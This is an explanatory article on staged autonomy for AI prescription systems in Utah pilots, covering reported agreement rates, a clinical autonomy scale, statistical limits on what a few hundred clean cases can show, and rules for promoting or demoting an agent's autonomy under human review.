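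Results for the first five months came out in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. In roughly 6.5% of all cases (0.72 × 0.09), therefore, the system recommended a renewal that the doctor did not support. The 91% agreement rate would miss Nolla's target of 95%, although the two companies may count agreement differently. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the state has started an independent review.

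On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot before results were in, according to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied the next day that a doctor still reviewed every recommendation. That addresses the concern for patients in the first phase, but not for those who come later.

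### Where the stages fall on a clinical scale

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for clinical AI. The acne examples are added here for illustration.

| Clinical level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system explains how acne treatments work |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It suggests a cream, and a doctor writes the prescription |
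| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It writes the prescription, which goes out once a doctor approves |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It sends prescriptions from a fixed list by itself |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It runs the treatment for months and changes it as the skin responds |

(These levels are unrelated to ExxonMobil's A levels.)

A level applies to one action in one workflow, so a single product can have several. The most important boundaries are between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the system starts to prepare actions that a computer can carry out. Unlike a suggestion, a finished prescription needs only a click to take effect, so Liu and Liu require a person's explicit and informed consent in each case. At A3, people have agreed beforehand to a type of action, and the system carries out each one without asking.

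Nolla's first stage and Doctronic's first phase are both at A2. Nolla's second and third stages are both at A3, because they differ only in how much a doctor checks afterwards. The largest transfer of authority therefore comes with the 101st patient, when the second stage begins. From then on, a wrong prescription can reach a patient before any doctor sees it, and a weekly review may find the mistake only after the patient has taken the drug for several days.

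Utah may soon write a similar distinction into law. In November, the state published a draft under which a doctor's review counts only if the doctor judges the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a review doesn't count if the doctor checks only a sample, checks afterwards, or has too many outputs to judge each one. The last exclusion addresses approval fatigue, because a system classified as A2 works much like one at A3 if a tired doctor approves everything. Systems that act without a meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Nolla's.

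Liu and Liu's scale is a proposal, and their examples show how to classify systems, not whether those systems are safe. They also consider greater autonomy optional, so a clinic could reasonably stay at A1 or A2.

### What 100 or 500 clean cases can prove

Suppose a system makes a certain error at a true rate *p*, independently from one patient to the next. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

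(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

| Patients without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Chance that a harm occurring once in 10,000 cases has not yet appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 98% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero. But a system that causes serious harm once in 10,000 cases would still have a 95% chance of completing 500 cases without any, so 500 clean cases aren't enough to distinguish it from a system that never causes serious harm. Ruling out that rate takes about 30,000 clean cases.

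Nolla's agreement target is 95%, so the system passes even if doctors disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions. In that case, the upper limit on its true rate of disagreement would be about 10%. A system with a true agreement rate of 91%, the figure Doctronic reported, would still have about a one in ten chance of meeting the target over 100 patients.

The target for serious adverse events is zero, so the 3/*n* rule does apply to it. But in the first stage, doctors can stop a dangerous prescription before anyone uses it, so a clean record there is partly due to them. Only the second stage tests what happens when the system prescribes alone. If the 500 patients include the first 100, the second stage has 400, and the limit is 3/400, or 0.75%.

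These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a share *d*, the limit rises to about 3/(*nd*). If they miss half the errors, for example, the limit is 6% after 100 patients and 1.2% after 500. A second doctor helps, but not when the patient has left out something important and both doctors work from the same photographs and answers.

The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones. People who try a new app in its first weeks may have milder acne or fewer other illnesses than those who join after a year. If few of the first 500 patients have a particular skin type or take a particular medicine, the record is weak evidence about later patients who do. Harms that take months to appear may also go uncounted, because the first two stages could be over in twelve weeks.

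The third stage adds evidence slowly. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month (an invented figure), doctors would review a sample of 100. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong, one month's sample would contain no errors 37% of the time, and three months of samples would contain none about 5% of the time. At that pace, doctors would need 25 years to review 30,000 cases. Reports of side effects could add evidence faster because they can come from any patient, and Nolla would issue 30,000 prescriptions in 30 months. But patients would have to report the harm and connect it to the treatment, and 30 months is still longer than the 12-month agreement.

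### A rule for promotion and demotion

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets out a general rule for widening an agent's autonomy separately for each skill. An agent might send appointment reminders alone while a person still approves its letters to patients. For each skill, the agent first observes, then produces drafts in isolation, then prepares outputs for a person to approve, and finally acts alone under monitoring.

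People review the agent's work in batches, or windows, of equal size. Let *r*ₜ be the share of outputs that they had to correct in the latest window. After the observation stage, the agent moves up only if

*r*ₜ < *r*ₜ₋₃ and *r*ₜ ≤ τ and *Q* = 1 and *H* = 1

The correction rate must be lower than it was three windows earlier, and no higher than a fixed threshold τ. *Q* is 1 if enough of the outputs reach a minimum quality score, a condition that applies only where a validated scoring method exists. *H* is 1 if a person has explicitly authorised the promotion, so an agent cannot promote itself, however good its record.

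If the correction rate rises above a second threshold, or the system detects that its inputs have become too unfamiliar, the skill drops back automatically, without anyone's approval. To regain its level, the agent has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion when a needless demotion takes some of a reviewer's time and a late one harms people.

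Under the formula's first condition, an agent that needs no corrections from the start never qualifies for promotion, because its correction rate can't fall. An agent that improves from ten corrections per window to one may qualify. Dropping the improvement requirement once the rate is below τ would fix this.

A low correction rate, like a low refusal rate, may only mean that reviewers have stopped looking, so Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional errors. The problem is worse at the top level, where people intervene only in exceptional cases, so the correction rate can fall simply because nobody reviews the routine ones. A random sample like Nolla's would be a better measure. Suppose the system lost its right to prescribe alone whenever doctors corrected more than five of 100 sampled prescriptions. If its true error rate jumped to 10% and doctors noticed every error, the first sample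 after the jump would remove that right about 94% of the time. If the error rate stayed at 2%, fewer than 2% of samples would trigger a false alarm.

Nobody has yet shown that the promotion rule works. Weber and Taneja's experiment used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and had one language model score another's answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received material on a professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, then recovered when the system switched to another way of producing answers. No agent moved up or down a level, so the experiment tested the scoring and the recovery but not the decision to grant autonomy.

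Nolla's published conditions resemble the promotion half of the rule, requiring evidence first and then the state's written approval, but they include no automatic demotion. In the renewal pilot, the state can demand changes, but only after someone notices a risk and decides to act.

### The case for stages and its limits

The best argument for stages is that they expose common faults while few people can be hurt. If a system chose the wrong treatment for 5% of patients, releasing it to 10,000 people at once would produce about 500 wrong prescriptions. In Nolla's first stage, the doctors would see about five and could stop each before it reached the patient.

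Widening autonomy in stages also gives regulators evidence they would otherwise lack. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, thinks the lack of proof that the tools work is a bigger obstacle than policy, as Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) adds that a supervised trial can reveal which steps in the existing process protect patients and which only cause delay. To do this, a trial has to measure benefits as well as errors. An error rate of 0.6% might be better or worse for patients than seeing a hurried doctor or no doctor, and neither of Nolla's two published targets includes that comparison.

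Rare harms are a serious objection because no practical number of early patients will reveal them. The short list of treatments protects patients against them better than the thresholds do, because it limits how bad a mistake can be, including mistakes that nobody has seen yet. The same 500 cases would be much weaker grounds for letting a system prescribe a drug that occasionally kills, so a regulator would need far more cases or would have to keep requiring a doctor's approval.

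The 3/*n* calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If Nolla replaced its model after 500 patients, the new model would have a record of zero patients, even though the app looked the same. If the model is part of the approved proposal, replacing it needs the state's written consent. Utah's draft law would require hospitals to log which version of each AI tool they run, which would at least show which version the record belongs to.

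Sending every new version back to the first stage would be the safest policy, but it would discourage improvements, including safety fixes. Because the list of treatments is short, Nolla could check a new version with less work by running it on the recorded cases of earlier patients and comparing its choices with the old ones. If the two versions differed in 15 of 500 cases, doctors would need to review only those 15, since the earlier reviews would still cover the rest. The new version could still make mistakes with kinds of patients who weren't among the 500, so doctors would have to keep sampling its prescriptions after the switch.
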